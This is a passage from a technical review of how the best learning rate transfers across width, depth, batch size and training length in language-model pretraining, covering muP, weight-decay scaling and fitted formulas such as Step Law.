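Lingle's largest experiment went from 2 million to 10 billion parameters by increasing the width of a 12-block model from 128 to 8,192. The 10-billion-parameter model trained on 190 billion tokens. When the tested rates were spaced by a factor of four, the best base rate was again 1/64 at every size. When they were spaced by a factor of two, it was 1/64 for the two smaller models and 1/32 for the two larger ones. Fitting a parabola to the three lowest points of each sweep gives steadier estimates of about 0.013, 0.020, 0.026 and 0.030, from the smallest model to the largest. By these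 estimates, the best base rate rose 2.3-fold while the width grew 64-fold. Still, using the smallest model's best rate raised the largest model's loss by only 0.006 nats. When Lingle turned off weight decay in the smallest model, its best rate became 1/32, the same as at 10 billion parameters.

### Transfer across width, depth and batch size

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a wider set of rules in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*. Their parametrisation, Complete(d)P, corrects CompleteP's rules for Adam's $\epsilon$ and extends them to query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before the model compares them. It also adjusts the learning rate for batch size and training length.

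If the batch becomes four times larger while the number of tokens stays the same, training takes a quarter as many steps and each gradient has half as much random noise. If noise dominates the gradients, the amount Adam divides by also halves, so the useful part of each step doubles. Doubling the learning rate doubles it again, so a quarter as many steps produce the same total progress. This also doubles the random part of each step, but random movements add up with the square root of the number of steps. That square root has halved, so their total stays the same too. The learning rate should therefore grow with the square root of the batch size. Weight decay should grow by the same factor to keep the total shrinkage over the run unchanged.

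In tests with three seeds per setting, the best learning rate transferred across batch sizes with this rule and shifted without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the rule to fail for very large batches, where each step is too coarse for the approximation.

The best learning rate also transferred across depth, with a depth exponent of either 0.5 or 1. This conflicts with Dey and colleagues' finding that transfer gets worse at 0.5. Removing query-key normalisation didn't reproduce their result. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that Dey and colleagues' released code used the same $\epsilon$ for all weights, against their own recommendation, but nobody has shown that this caused the difference. The largest model reached a slightly lower loss at 0.5, whereas Pot and colleagues' deeper models did better at 1.

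### A learning rate for each module

In the proxy model, all layers usually share one learning rate, but there is little reason to expect one rate to suit them all. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore divided the model into 13 types of module, such as the embedding table or the first feedforward matrix. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initial scale and Adam settings for each type, as well as multipliers on the outputs of blocks at different depths, for a total of 79 hyperparameters.

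Ordinary random search works badly with so many per-module settings, because the learning rate at which training diverges differs between modules, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and also depends on the learning rates of other modules. The team instead searched near the best settings found so far. Each trial multiplied every setting by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, and the range narrowed when 100 trials brought no improvement. The search used a proxy model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens. It took 6,730 GPU-hours, although 99% of the improvement over the best shared settings came in the first 3,168.

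At this size, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the model with separate settings. When the team tuned only the learning rates, most of the benefit came from giving each type of module its own rate. Also varying the rates with depth helped slightly, but tuning every layer independently added almost nothing.

The settings also transferred to larger models. For a deeper target, the team matched blocks by their relative position, so a block halfway through the target took its settings from halfway through the proxy. At 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, about 420 times the proxy's compute, separate settings gave a 27% speed-up over shared ones. (The paper's opening figure instead gives a speed-up of 1.32 times at about 600 times the compute, and a caption describes the same runs as having 7.2 billion parameters, so the exact size of the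 largest test is unclear.)

The benefit was therefore much smaller than on the proxy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or whether separate settings matter less in large models.

### Proxies that are too small

The proxy's small size may have been part of the problem. It was about as small as the 58-million-parameter model whose best shared rate was slightly off at 483 million parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspect that searching for the 79 settings at 136 million parameters, where the best rate had nearly settled, would have given better results but taken much more compute.

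Small proxies can mislead because they are far from the infinite-size limit that the scaling rules describe.

The best learning rate can also seem to settle as width grows and then move again. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives an example in which a two-layer network learns a synthetic task with Adam under muP. As the network widened, the best rate steadily approached 0.1, then jumped at width 8,192. The paper suggests that the two layers have different best rates, and that the second layer starts to matter more for the loss at large widths. When the second layer's rate was divided by 50, each curve of loss against learning rate had roughly one minimum, and the network reached a lower loss. Nobody has shown that the best rate jumps this way in language models, but the example shows that a rate that is stable across several small proxies can still change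 in larger models.

### Other architectures and optimizers

Some of the closest transfer on record comes from looped language models, which pass text through the same blocks several times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) used the HyperP rules with a base learning rate of 0.014 for every model. The regret was at most 0.004 nats across three widths, and at most 0.005 nats when training length varied. Results were similar for models without loops.

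The best rate can drift more with optimizers that transform whole gradient matrices, as Muon does. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that under muP the best rate rose with width for AdaMuon and for some versions of Shampoo, an older optimizer of this kind. Late in training, updates affected the activations less in wider models, which may explain why those models needed a higher rate. Processing large matrices in fixed-size blocks improved transfer, as did explicitly controlling the spectral norm of each update. Even without these changes, transferred rates worked better under muP than under SP.

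*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studied a design that keeps weights and activations at a fixed length. With muP-style corrections, the best learning rate rose slightly with width, and a modified parametrisation removed almost all of this drift. Applying Depth-muP's learning-rate correction caused a much larger drift with depth. The design's blocks have trainable output multipliers, which may interfere with Depth-muP because it assumes fixed ones.

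The learning rate also transferred poorly across depth in an image-classification test. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned muP's learning rate on a small 12-layer model and used it on a larger dataset, ImageNet. The rate worked well for wider models of the same depth, but a much deeper model learned too little, as expected without a depth correction.

### How precisely these tests locate the best rate

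A sweep with learning rates spaced a factor of four apart can miss a substantial drift in the optimum. Even if the same rate is best at every size, the true optimum could be as high as twice that rate or as low as half of it. With the curvature that Fong and colleagues measured, an error of that size raises the loss by about 0.009 nats.

In Lingle's test of multi-query attention, where all query heads share one set of keys and values, the best learning rate stayed the same. According to Chickering and colleagues' theory, however, the key and value matrices need a higher rate as more heads share them. For Lingle's widest model the correction would be a factor of 2.5, which a grid with fourfold steps between rates could easily miss.

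Random variation between runs also limits precision. Fong and colleagues repeated part of their 62-million-parameter sweep with a second seed, and the best learning rate moved to the neighbouring value. They estimated that a run's final loss varies by about 0.003 nats, which is more than the increase in loss from a rate that is off by a factor of 1.4. A single sweep therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring rates, and a small drift between two model sizes may be noise. Fitting a curve to several runs and repeating runs both help, but Lingle used only one seed for every model wider than 128.

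The largest model in these sweeps had 10 billion parameters, about a seventeenth the size of the largest GPT-3 model from 2020. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' largest runs used transferred settings with no further tuning, so those runs can't show how far the settings were from the best ones at that size.

### Which released models use these rules?

Developers have documented using muP in several open models. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) cites reports on Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon and models from LLM360 and Cohere. Cerebras-GPT included models with up to 13 billion parameters, but according to Lingle, its developers applied muP only to those with up to 2.7 billion.

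Kosson and colleagues think that some of the best-known commercial models probably use similar methods, but the evidence is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI employees helped write, but this doesn't establish how OpenAI chose GPT-4's learning rate.

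## What makes the transfer work in practice?

muP's rules assume that weight updates stay aligned with the inputs they act on. Measurements from language-model training show that this holds only briefly. Other experiments removed muP's rules one at a time and found that most of them matter little. The best learning rate still transfers in these experiments, but muP's derivation explains only part of the reason.

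### Transfer without muP

*Tensor Programs V* argued that muP is the only parametrisation of its type that allows transfer. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, using transformers with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared SP, muP, NTP and the mean-field parametrisation, and gave each one separate learning-rate rules for the embedding, hidden and output layers. The main runs lasted 50,000 steps and used no weight decay.

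With Adam, all four parametrisations came close to transferring. The best base learning rate scaled with width to the power of −0.05 under SP, −0.02 under NTP and −0.06 under muP. An exponent of 0 would mean perfect transfer, and −0.06 lowers the best rate by only a quarter when width increases 128-fold. The mean-field parametrisation drifted more, with an exponent of 0.26, partly because its gradients became so small that Adam's $\epsilon$ outweighed them.

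The rule that worked for SP keeps SP's initial weights but uses muP's Adam learning rates for each type of layer. At 26.8 billion parameters, SP with these rates reached a loss of 2.572, against 2.599 for muP. Both used extra multipliers for each type of layer, tuned at width 1,024. SP with a single learning rate for all layers and no tuned multipliers reached only 2.625. Everett and colleagues point out that in the GPT-3 comparison in *Tensor Programs V*, only muP had per-layer learning rates and tuned multipliers, so the comparison can't show that muP beats an equally well-tuned SP.

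The theory had ruled out SP by making another alignment assumption, that changes in the last hidden activations align fully with the initial output weights. Under that assumption, SP's logits grow as $\sqrt{n}$. If the alignment stays weak, SP can learn features at any width. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that slow growth, too small to see in their models, could still destabilise much wider ones, although their widest model was already wider than the largest GPT-3.

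They also measured alignment during training, on a scale where 0.5 means that a layer's weights are unrelated to its inputs and 1 means full alignment. In models trained with Adam, the feedforward layers never exceeded 0.8. muP's output layer rose above 0.9 early on and then fell back. With no alignment, the hidden learning rate would need to fall only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But when they used that rule, the best base rate for SP, NTP and muP fell with width by roughly another factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $1/n$ rule therefore worked better than one would expect from the alignment measurements.

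### How long the alignment lasts

Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment of individual updates. They describe a step by how much it changes a layer's output $Y$ relative to the output's current size:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = R\,\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

The norms are Frobenius norms, and the fraction on the right is the relative update, the size of the step divided by the size of the weights. The alignment ratio $R$ compares how well the update aligns with the layer's inputs to how well the weights do. Under muP's assumptions, the update stays aligned at any width while the random weights become less aligned as the width $n$ grows, so $R$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$. muP compensates by scaling the hidden learning rate as $1/n$ and the initial weights as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes the relative update shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

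The team trained 20-block LLaMA-style language models for 20,000 steps (21 billion tokens) and recorded these quantities every ten steps. At the start, $R$ was larger in wider models, as muP requires. It then fell quickly to about 1 at every width. Halfway through training it was close to 1 in all the layers they measured, whereas muP's assumptions imply about 45 at width 2,048.

Large batches are part of the reason. When a gradient step uses a batch of $B$ tokens, each token affects how a layer's output changes for every token in the batch. A token's own contribution to the update aligns perfectly with its input. If the tokens are unrelated, the contribution from each of the other $B-1$ tokens is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the layer's width, but their random sum is about $\sqrt{B}$ times as large as one of them. Their combined contribution is therefore about $\sqrt{B/n}$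 times the token's own. muP's theory takes $n$ to infinity with $B$ fixed, so this ratio goes to zero. In these runs $B$ was about a million, so the ratio was about 23 at width 2,048.

Early in training, gradients from different tokens mostly point in similar directions, so the update stays well aligned with the inputs despite the large batch. The gradients become less similar as the model learns. Meanwhile, the weights come to consist mostly of accumulated updates rather than their random initial values, so they align with the inputs about as well as the latest update does. This would explain why $R$ settles near 1.

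### How weight decay sets the size of updates

If $R$ is about 1 at every width, the relative update should also be about the same at every width, and weight decay can keep it so. Let $\rho$ be the typical size of a weight. In each step of AdamW, decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the optimizer adds a change of about $\eta$. If that change is unrelated to the current weights, the squares add:

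$$\rho^2 \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2\rho^2 + \eta^2$$

The weights stop growing or shrinking when the two effects balance:

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\rho} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

In the long run, then, the relative update depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay. (Successive updates in real training are correlated, so the formula is approximate, and the weights in these experiments reached their balance sooner than it predicts.)

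When a model becomes $m$ times wider, muP divides the hidden learning rate by $m$. Standard weight decay, the default in the PyTorch library, leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the long-run relative update falls by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, as muP prescribes. CompleteP instead multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$, a rule called independent weight decay. This keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant, so the long-run relative update stays the same. The learning rate failed to transfer across Lingle's models without independent weight decay.

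The table works this out for a 16-fold increase in width, using the simple model above and ignoring the learning-rate schedule.

| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden learning rate $\eta$ | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Product $\eta\lambda$ | 0.0008 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| Relative update at the start | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
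| Relative update in the long run | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If muP's assumptions held throughout training, standard decay would be the right choice. Kosson and colleagues' sweeps show that it's the wrong one. These are the best base learning rates under muP's scaling:

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
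| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With standard decay, the best base learning rate rose eightfold. Since muP had divided it by 16, the actual hidden-layer rate only halved, from 0.008 to 0.004, so the higher base rate canceled most of muP's scaling. Independent decay lets a developer find the best rate on a small model, but it didn't produce better models. At width 2,048 and the best rate for each, the loss was 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay.

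A short test can miss this problem, because the weights take roughly $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps to approach their balance. By that estimate, the model with standard decay in the first table would need 10,000 steps and the other two about 600.

To check that relative updates were responsible, the team also removed weight decay and rescaled the weights to their initial norms after every step, so that the learning rate directly set the relative update. The best relative update fell with width roughly as muP predicts in runs of 100 steps, but hardly changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps.

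Everett and colleagues' results with a different optimizer support the same conclusion. They multiplied each Adam update by the size of the weights it acts on, which also fixes the relative update. At 26.8 billion parameters, the standard parameterization reached a loss of 2.577 when the relative updates stayed constant as width increased, and 2.613 at best when they shrank as full alignment requires.

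### muP as a form of warmup

The smaller hidden-layer learning rate still matters at the start of training. A wide model that uses muP with independent decay has the same product $\eta\lambda$ as one that keeps the narrow model's learning rate and weight decay, so their relative updates end up about the same size. But the first updates are $m$ times smaller under muP, and the difference disappears only as the weights approach their balance. This has much the same effect as learning-rate warmup, the gradual increase in the rate at the start of most training runs.

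Kosson and colleagues therefore tried replacing muP's hidden-layer scaling with more warmup. With no scaling and an ordinary linear warmup over the first 10% of training, the best learning rate halved between widths 128 and 2,048. Extending the warmup to half of training made this drift worse. With either of two extra warmup factors that start at $1/m$ and rise roughly exponentially, the best rate was 0.008 at all three widths tested.

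These schedules only approximate muP. They were less stable than muP at high learning rates, and at width 2,048 they gave training losses of 2.800 and 2.808, against 2.792 for muP. The lowest loss, 2.785, came from the model with no scaling and ordinary warmup, trained at its own best rate. In ResNet image classifiers, the extra warmup wasn't needed, though the learning rate still transferred better with independent decay than with standard decay.

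The same simple model may explain why learning rates can transfer without weight decay. When $\lambda=0$, each step adds $\eta^2$ to $\rho^2$. Once the accumulated updates outweigh the initial weights, $\rho$ is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, and the relative update is about $1/\sqrt{t}$ regardless of the learning rate. The learning rate then matters mainly at the beginning, when muP's assumptions roughly hold. Kosson and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, and it could also explain why the $1/n$ rule worked in Everett and colleagues' runs.

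### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli asked which of muP's rules produce the improvement over SP. They first needed a way to compare the quality of transfer, since a best learning rate that stays constant across widths is of little use if the loss is poor or unpredictable. Their framework fits one formula to the losses at all widths and learning rates. Near the best rate at each width $n$, the formula is a parabola in $\log_2\eta$. The lowest loss, the position of the minimum and the curvature each follow a power law in $n$.

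The first metric, the predictability error, is the mean squared difference between the measured losses and the formula's predictions. Another, the asymptotic loss gap, estimates how much higher a parametrisation's loss would be at infinite width than that of the best one tested.

The robustness exponent, $\kappa$, describes what happens to errors in the transferred rate. Suppose the gap between the best loss at width $n$ and its infinite-width limit shrinks as $n^{-q}$, the distance of the best log rate from its limit shrinks as $n^{-r}$, and the curvature changes as $n^{s}$. (The paper writes $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for these exponents.) Using the limiting rate at width $n$ then causes a regret proportional to $n^{s-2r}$. Dividing this by the improvement still available from more width gives a quantity proportional to $n^{\kappa}$, with

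$$\kappa = q - 2r + s$$

Errors matter less as the model widens if $\kappa$ is negative, and more if it is positive. When the best rate barely changes, $r$ is hard to estimate, and the fitting procedure returns a large value, capped at 2. The sign of $\kappa$ is therefore more informative than its size.

Kalra and Barkeshli trained 12-block transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, using AdamW for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens. In this setup, muP and SP differ in four ways: the embedding learning rate, the LayerNorm learning rate, the initial variance of the output weights, and the scaling of attention scores. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these choices.

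SP did surprisingly well on two of the metrics. Its $\kappa$ was strongly negative, and its asymptotic loss was only slightly worse than muP's. However, its predictability error was about three times muP's because training was unstable near the best learning rate. Giving SP's embedding layer muP's higher learning rate removed the instability and brought SP level with muP on all three metrics. Giving muP's embedding layer SP's lower rate made muP unstable.

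The other changes had smaller or stranger effects:

- Changing the output variance in SP made almost no difference. This is the same difference that makes SP's best rate go to zero in Hayou's proof for linear networks. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warmup compensates for it by steering training towards flatter parts of the loss surface. muP itself transferred unreliably when warmup took up 5% of training or less.
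- A higher LayerNorm rate made SP much less stable, with about ten times the predictability error, yet it led to the best losses at large widths.
- Switching the attention scaling made $\kappa$ positive in both SP and muP. This is as puzzling as Lingle's attention result, because the heads here also had the same size at every width.

The embedding layer's learning rate matters most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a muP run, a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 nats remained at the end, and lowering it earlier made the result worse. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instabilities. They expected a slow embedding layer to delay learning, but can't fully explain why it destabilises training. The effect also appears outside language models, as a higher learning rate for the first layer removed most of the drift in small image classifiers.

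The results on weight decay are mixed. In runs of fixed length, a little decay made the losses of stable parametrisations more predictable, but the asymptotic loss got steadily worse as decay increased, with the gap growing from about 0.01 nats to about 1 nat at the strongest setting. When training length grew with model size, at 20 tokens per parameter (TPP), this increase in loss mostly disappeared, but transfer became less robust, with $\kappa$ rising from negative values towards zero. All these runs held $\eta\lambda$ constant across widths, as independent decay does, so that rule may not suit wider models that also train for longer.

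### Do these explanations conflict?

Kalra and Barkeshli argue that weight decay does not play the central role. In their experiments, the most stable parametrisations transferred without it, and adding it didn't fix the unstable ones. But the two studies mostly tested different things. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding learning rate the same at every width and varied the scaling of the hidden layers. Kalra and Barkeshli scaled the hidden learning rate as $1/n$ in all 16 combinations and varied everything else. They also never used standard weight decay, the setting in which Kosson and colleagues saw transfer fail. A model can need both a high embedding learning rate and hidden updates of the right relative size.

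The studies disagree about training without weight decay. In Kosson and colleagues' sweeps without it, the best base learning rate rose fourfold with width, although all of that rise occurred below width 512. Everett and colleagues and Kalra and Barkeshli found good transfer without decay, so decay is not necessary for transfer. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that standard decay spoils transfer in long AdamW runs with muP's learning rates, and that independent decay restores it.

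muP's defenders have good replies to much of this. The theory describes a fixed number of steps in a very wide network, and in the 100-step runs its prediction was roughly right. The constant embedding rate is one of muP's own rules, so the ablations show which part of muP matters most, not that muP is mistaken. Kosson and colleagues themselves call muP with independent decay a perfectly valid method. The measurements of alignment also depend on the definition. Haas and colleagues (2025) considered the total change in the weights since the start of training, not single updates, and concluded that changes in alignment were not the reason why networks tolerate higher rates than muP prescribes.

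The claims that only muP allows transfer and that its alignment argument applies throughout training are harder to defend. The dispute matters little in practice, because all three studies succeeded with nearly the same recipe, which combines SP's initial weights with muP's learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers. Everett and colleagues tested it without weight decay at up to 26.8 billion parameters, while the experiments with independent weight decay stopped at about 1 billion.

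## What happens when training also gets longer?

The theory behind muP and CompleteP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the model grows. But developers who follow a compute-optimal recipe train larger models on more tokens. If the batch size stays the same, more tokens mean more steps, and longer runs usually need lower learning rates. muP doesn't correct for this, so the best base learning rate can change even when muP's rules for width work perfectly.

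### Longer runs need lower rates

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, measured the effect with more than 250 runs. They trained models with GPT-3's architectures, from 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on 25 to 800 billion tokens with a fixed batch of half a million tokens. At every size, the best learning rate fell as training got longer. For the smallest model, it fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00021 at 400 billion. This model's best rate also fell with longer training under muP.

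The usual explanation is gradient noise. With a high learning rate, the weights approach a good solution quickly but then keep fluctuating around it. Lowering the rate reduces the fluctuations but means the weights need more steps to get there, and a longer run provides those steps.

Bjorck and colleagues fitted a power law in $D$ for each model. The exponent was about −0.7 for the two smallest models and between −0.32 and −0.42 for the rest. For models with at least 760 million parameters, they propose

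$$\eta^* = 0.00155\,N^{-0.23}D^{-0.32}$$

with $N$ and $D$ in billions. The formula also predicted the best rates of a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama architecture, which they had left out of the fit.

Meta trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on a trillion tokens with a learning rate of 0.0003. Bjorck and colleagues extrapolated from runs of up to 100 billion tokens and estimated that the best rate was 0.000115. They estimate that Meta's higher rate raised the loss by at most 0.027 nats, and probably less, because the curve of loss against learning rate flattens as training gets longer. *Time Transfer* (2024) found the same flattening under muP in runs of up to 34 billion tokens.

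### Mistaking length for size

Suppose one model has four times as many parameters as another. The larger model's best learning rate depends on how many tokens it is trained on. The table gives that rate as a multiple of the smaller model's best rate, first under Bjorck and colleagues' formula and then under an ideal parametrisation that removes the effect of model size but not of training length.

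| Tokens for the larger model | Bjorck and colleagues' formula | Size effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Four times as many (same TPP) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| A quarter as many (same compute) | 1.13 | 1.56 |

A developer who tested the ideal parametrisation at a constant TPP would see the best base learning rate fall by a third and might conclude that it doesn't transfer. Along an IsoFLOP profile, the best base rate rises instead, because larger models train on fewer tokens. Under SP, the effects of model size and training length nearly cancel at equal compute, so the learning rate could appear to transfer.

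Some of the drifts in the best learning rate reported so far may be partly due to longer training. Fong and colleagues gave each model 410 million tokens per layer, so their deeper models also trained for longer. The fall in the best learning rate that they predicted under SP therefore combines the effects of width, depth and training length.

### Eight times more tokens

The square-root rule in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ when a run has $\kappa$ times as many steps. The total random movement then stays the same, while the total useful movement grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$. The rule closely matched the measured optimal learning rates, but only under a cosine schedule.

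Bjorck and colleagues' exponent of −0.32 is close to −1/3, an inverse cube root. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found the same exponent for MuonH. A cube root also appears in the theory of *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), but for a parameter other than the learning rate.

If the best rate for a short run is 0.004, the rules give the following rates for longer runs with the same batch size:

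| Rule | 8 times more tokens | 64 times more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, $D^{-1/2}$ | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Cube root, $D^{-1/3}$ | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| $D^{-0.32}$ | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |

Given the curvature that Fong and colleagues measured, choosing the wrong rule raises the loss by about 0.003 nats at 8 times more tokens and 0.011 at 64 times. Leaving the learning rate at 0.004 for the run with 8 times more tokens would raise it by 0.008 nats if the $D^{-0.32}$ rule is right and by 0.020 if the square-root rule is. Any of these rules is therefore much better than leaving the rate unchanged, and the choice between them matters mainly for long extrapolations.

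The square root lies within the range of exponents that Bjorck and colleagues measured, but a small proxy model may follow a steeper rule than its target. When they increased training tokens eightfold, the optimal learning rate fell by a factor of 4.3 for their 50-million-parameter model but only 1.9 for their 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Fitting the rate as a formula

Bjorck and colleagues' formula is an example of the main alternative to muP, which is to use one learning rate for all layers and predict its best value from a fit to many small runs. Some such formulas use only one variable. Porian and colleagues' fitted rate depends only on $N$, and DeepSeek's 2024 rule depends only on compute, with the learning rate falling as $C^{-0.125}$ and the batch size growing as $C^{0.327}$.

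The largest effort is Step Law, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 models on a total of about 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For each combination of model size and data, they searched over both learning rate and batch size. Their fit for the best pair is

$$\eta^* = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B^* = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and $D$ and the batch size $B$ are in tokens. (One sentence in the paper has the best rate rising with $N$, but the formula has it falling.)

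They tested the formula on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which they had kept out of the fit. The predicted settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best of 120 runs, while DeepSeek's rule and the rule from Bjorck and colleagues each gave a loss about 0.93% above it. At a loss of 2.3 nats, these gaps are about 0.002 and 0.021 nats. The comparison did not include muP.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the parameter count and hardly on the model's shape, but their results suggest that width has a modest effect. They compared eight model shapes, each with 429 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. The best learning rate was 0.0014 or 0.0020 at width 1,280 and 0.00098 in all three models of width 2,048. This drop is about what muP's $1/n$ rule predicts. A formula based only on parameter count can't capture it, so a fit made on models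 of one shape may give the wrong rate for wider or deeper ones.

### Why Step Law's rate rises with data

When the number of training tokens grows eightfold, Step Law multiplies the learning rate by 1.9, whereas Bjorck and colleagues' formula divides it by 1.9. The main difference is that Step Law also makes the batch 3.3 times larger, which allows a higher rate. When Bjorck and colleagues doubled the batch for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the best rate was higher, but it still fell with longer training at about the same pace.

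If the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size, Step Law's growing batch accounts for a little under half of the gap between the exponents. The growing batch would raise the best rate by a factor of $D^{0.29}$. Multiplying this by the $D^{-0.32}$ at a fixed batch gives $D^{-0.03}$, so the best rate should hardly change with training length. The schedule may account for some of the rest. Li and colleagues always lowered the rate to 0.00001 by the end of training, while Bjorck and colleagues lowered it to a tenth of its peak. With that second schedule, a high peak leaves a high final rate, and Li and colleagues found that the schedule shifts the best peak downwards.

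Lingle repeated the Step Law experiment with over 1,800 runs in the blog post *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size* and found similar exponents for $D$. Earlier attempts with more widely spaced learning rates had not found them. In a model with 109 million parameters, going from 128 million to 1 billion tokens quadrupled the best batch size and doubled the best learning rate. In four of the five model sizes, the best learning rate rose exactly with the square root of the best batch size between the shortest and longest runs, so training length had no visible effect on the learning rate beyond that relationship. However, these runs were very short, and the tested values were spaced by factors of $\sqrt{2}$ for learning rate and 2 for batch size, which is too coarse to show small effects.

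Other joint fits show a weaker trend. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the best batch size grew as $D^{0.46}$, but the exponent of the best learning rate in $D$ had a magnitude of only 0.086, so an eightfold increase in data changes the rate by less than 20%. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the predicted learning rates were off by 37% on average.

Papers also disagree about whether the best batch size keeps growing. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) argues that the published laws reflect a limited range of batch sizes. It found that the best learning rate was lower for large batches than for small ones, which contradicts the square-root rule. It also got good results by keeping the learning rate fixed while increasing the batch size during training.

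If a developer gets all the extra tokens from a larger batch, the number of steps stays the same. The square-root rules for batch size and length then cancel, and the learning rate should not need to change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. The cancellation may also have helped CompleteP in Dey and colleagues' runs at 20 TPP, where the batch grew with compute.

### Weight decay as the setting to change

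Weight decay makes a model gradually forget its earlier updates. If each step of AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, an update fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or $B/(\eta\lambda)$ tokens. As a fraction of the whole run, this memory is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

*Power Lines* (2025) found that the best value of $\tau$ falls as $\text{TPP}^{-0.527}$. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch of half a million tokens, the memory is 5 billion tokens, or 20% of a 25-billion-token run. If 20% is the best value for that run, the best value for the same model trained on 200 billion tokens is 6.7%, or 13.4 billion tokens, so $\eta\lambda$ must fall by a factor of 2.7. *Power Lines* recommends lowering the weight decay, here from 0.1 to about 0.037, and keeping the learning rate fixed.

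If the weight decay stays fixed instead, the learning rate has to make the whole adjustment. Solving for it gives

$$\eta^* \propto \frac{B}{\lambda}\,N^{-0.527}D^{-0.473}$$

So part of the fall in the best learning rate that Bjorck and colleagues measured may come from holding weight decay at 0.1. In their fit, the best rate scales with model size as $N^{-0.527}$. When only the width $n$ grows, $N$ is proportional to $n^2$, so the rate scales as about $n^{-1.05}$, almost exactly muP's rule for hidden layers. The base rate under muP should then depend on the amount of data but hardly on width.

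The square-root rule treats weight decay differently, dividing both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, which keeps $\tau$ constant. With eight times as many tokens, this lowers $\eta\lambda$ by a factor of 8, which is three times the factor *Power Lines* recommends. A developer should therefore take the learning rate and the weight decay from the same source.

Weight decay also makes the weights shrink during a long run, because the size they settle at falls as the schedule lowers the learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* lowers the weight decay along with the learning rate, which keeps the weights at a roughly constant size. With this change, a model with 932 million parameters, trained with Muon on about 600 tokens per active parameter, reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

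### A fitted formula against muP

Zhou, Xing and colleagues compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models trained on 500 billion tokens in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). For the fitted approach, they swept the learning rate on four models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 120 billion tokens each, and extrapolated the loss curves to longer runs. The best rate scaled as $N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$, close to Bjorck and colleagues' exponents.

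For the muP approach, they tuned the learning rate and initialisation on proxy models with 2 billion parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens. They then applied muP's width rules, a depth exponent of 1, and the square-root rule for training length. All runs used AdamW with a batch size of 4 million tokens and a constant learning rate after warmup.

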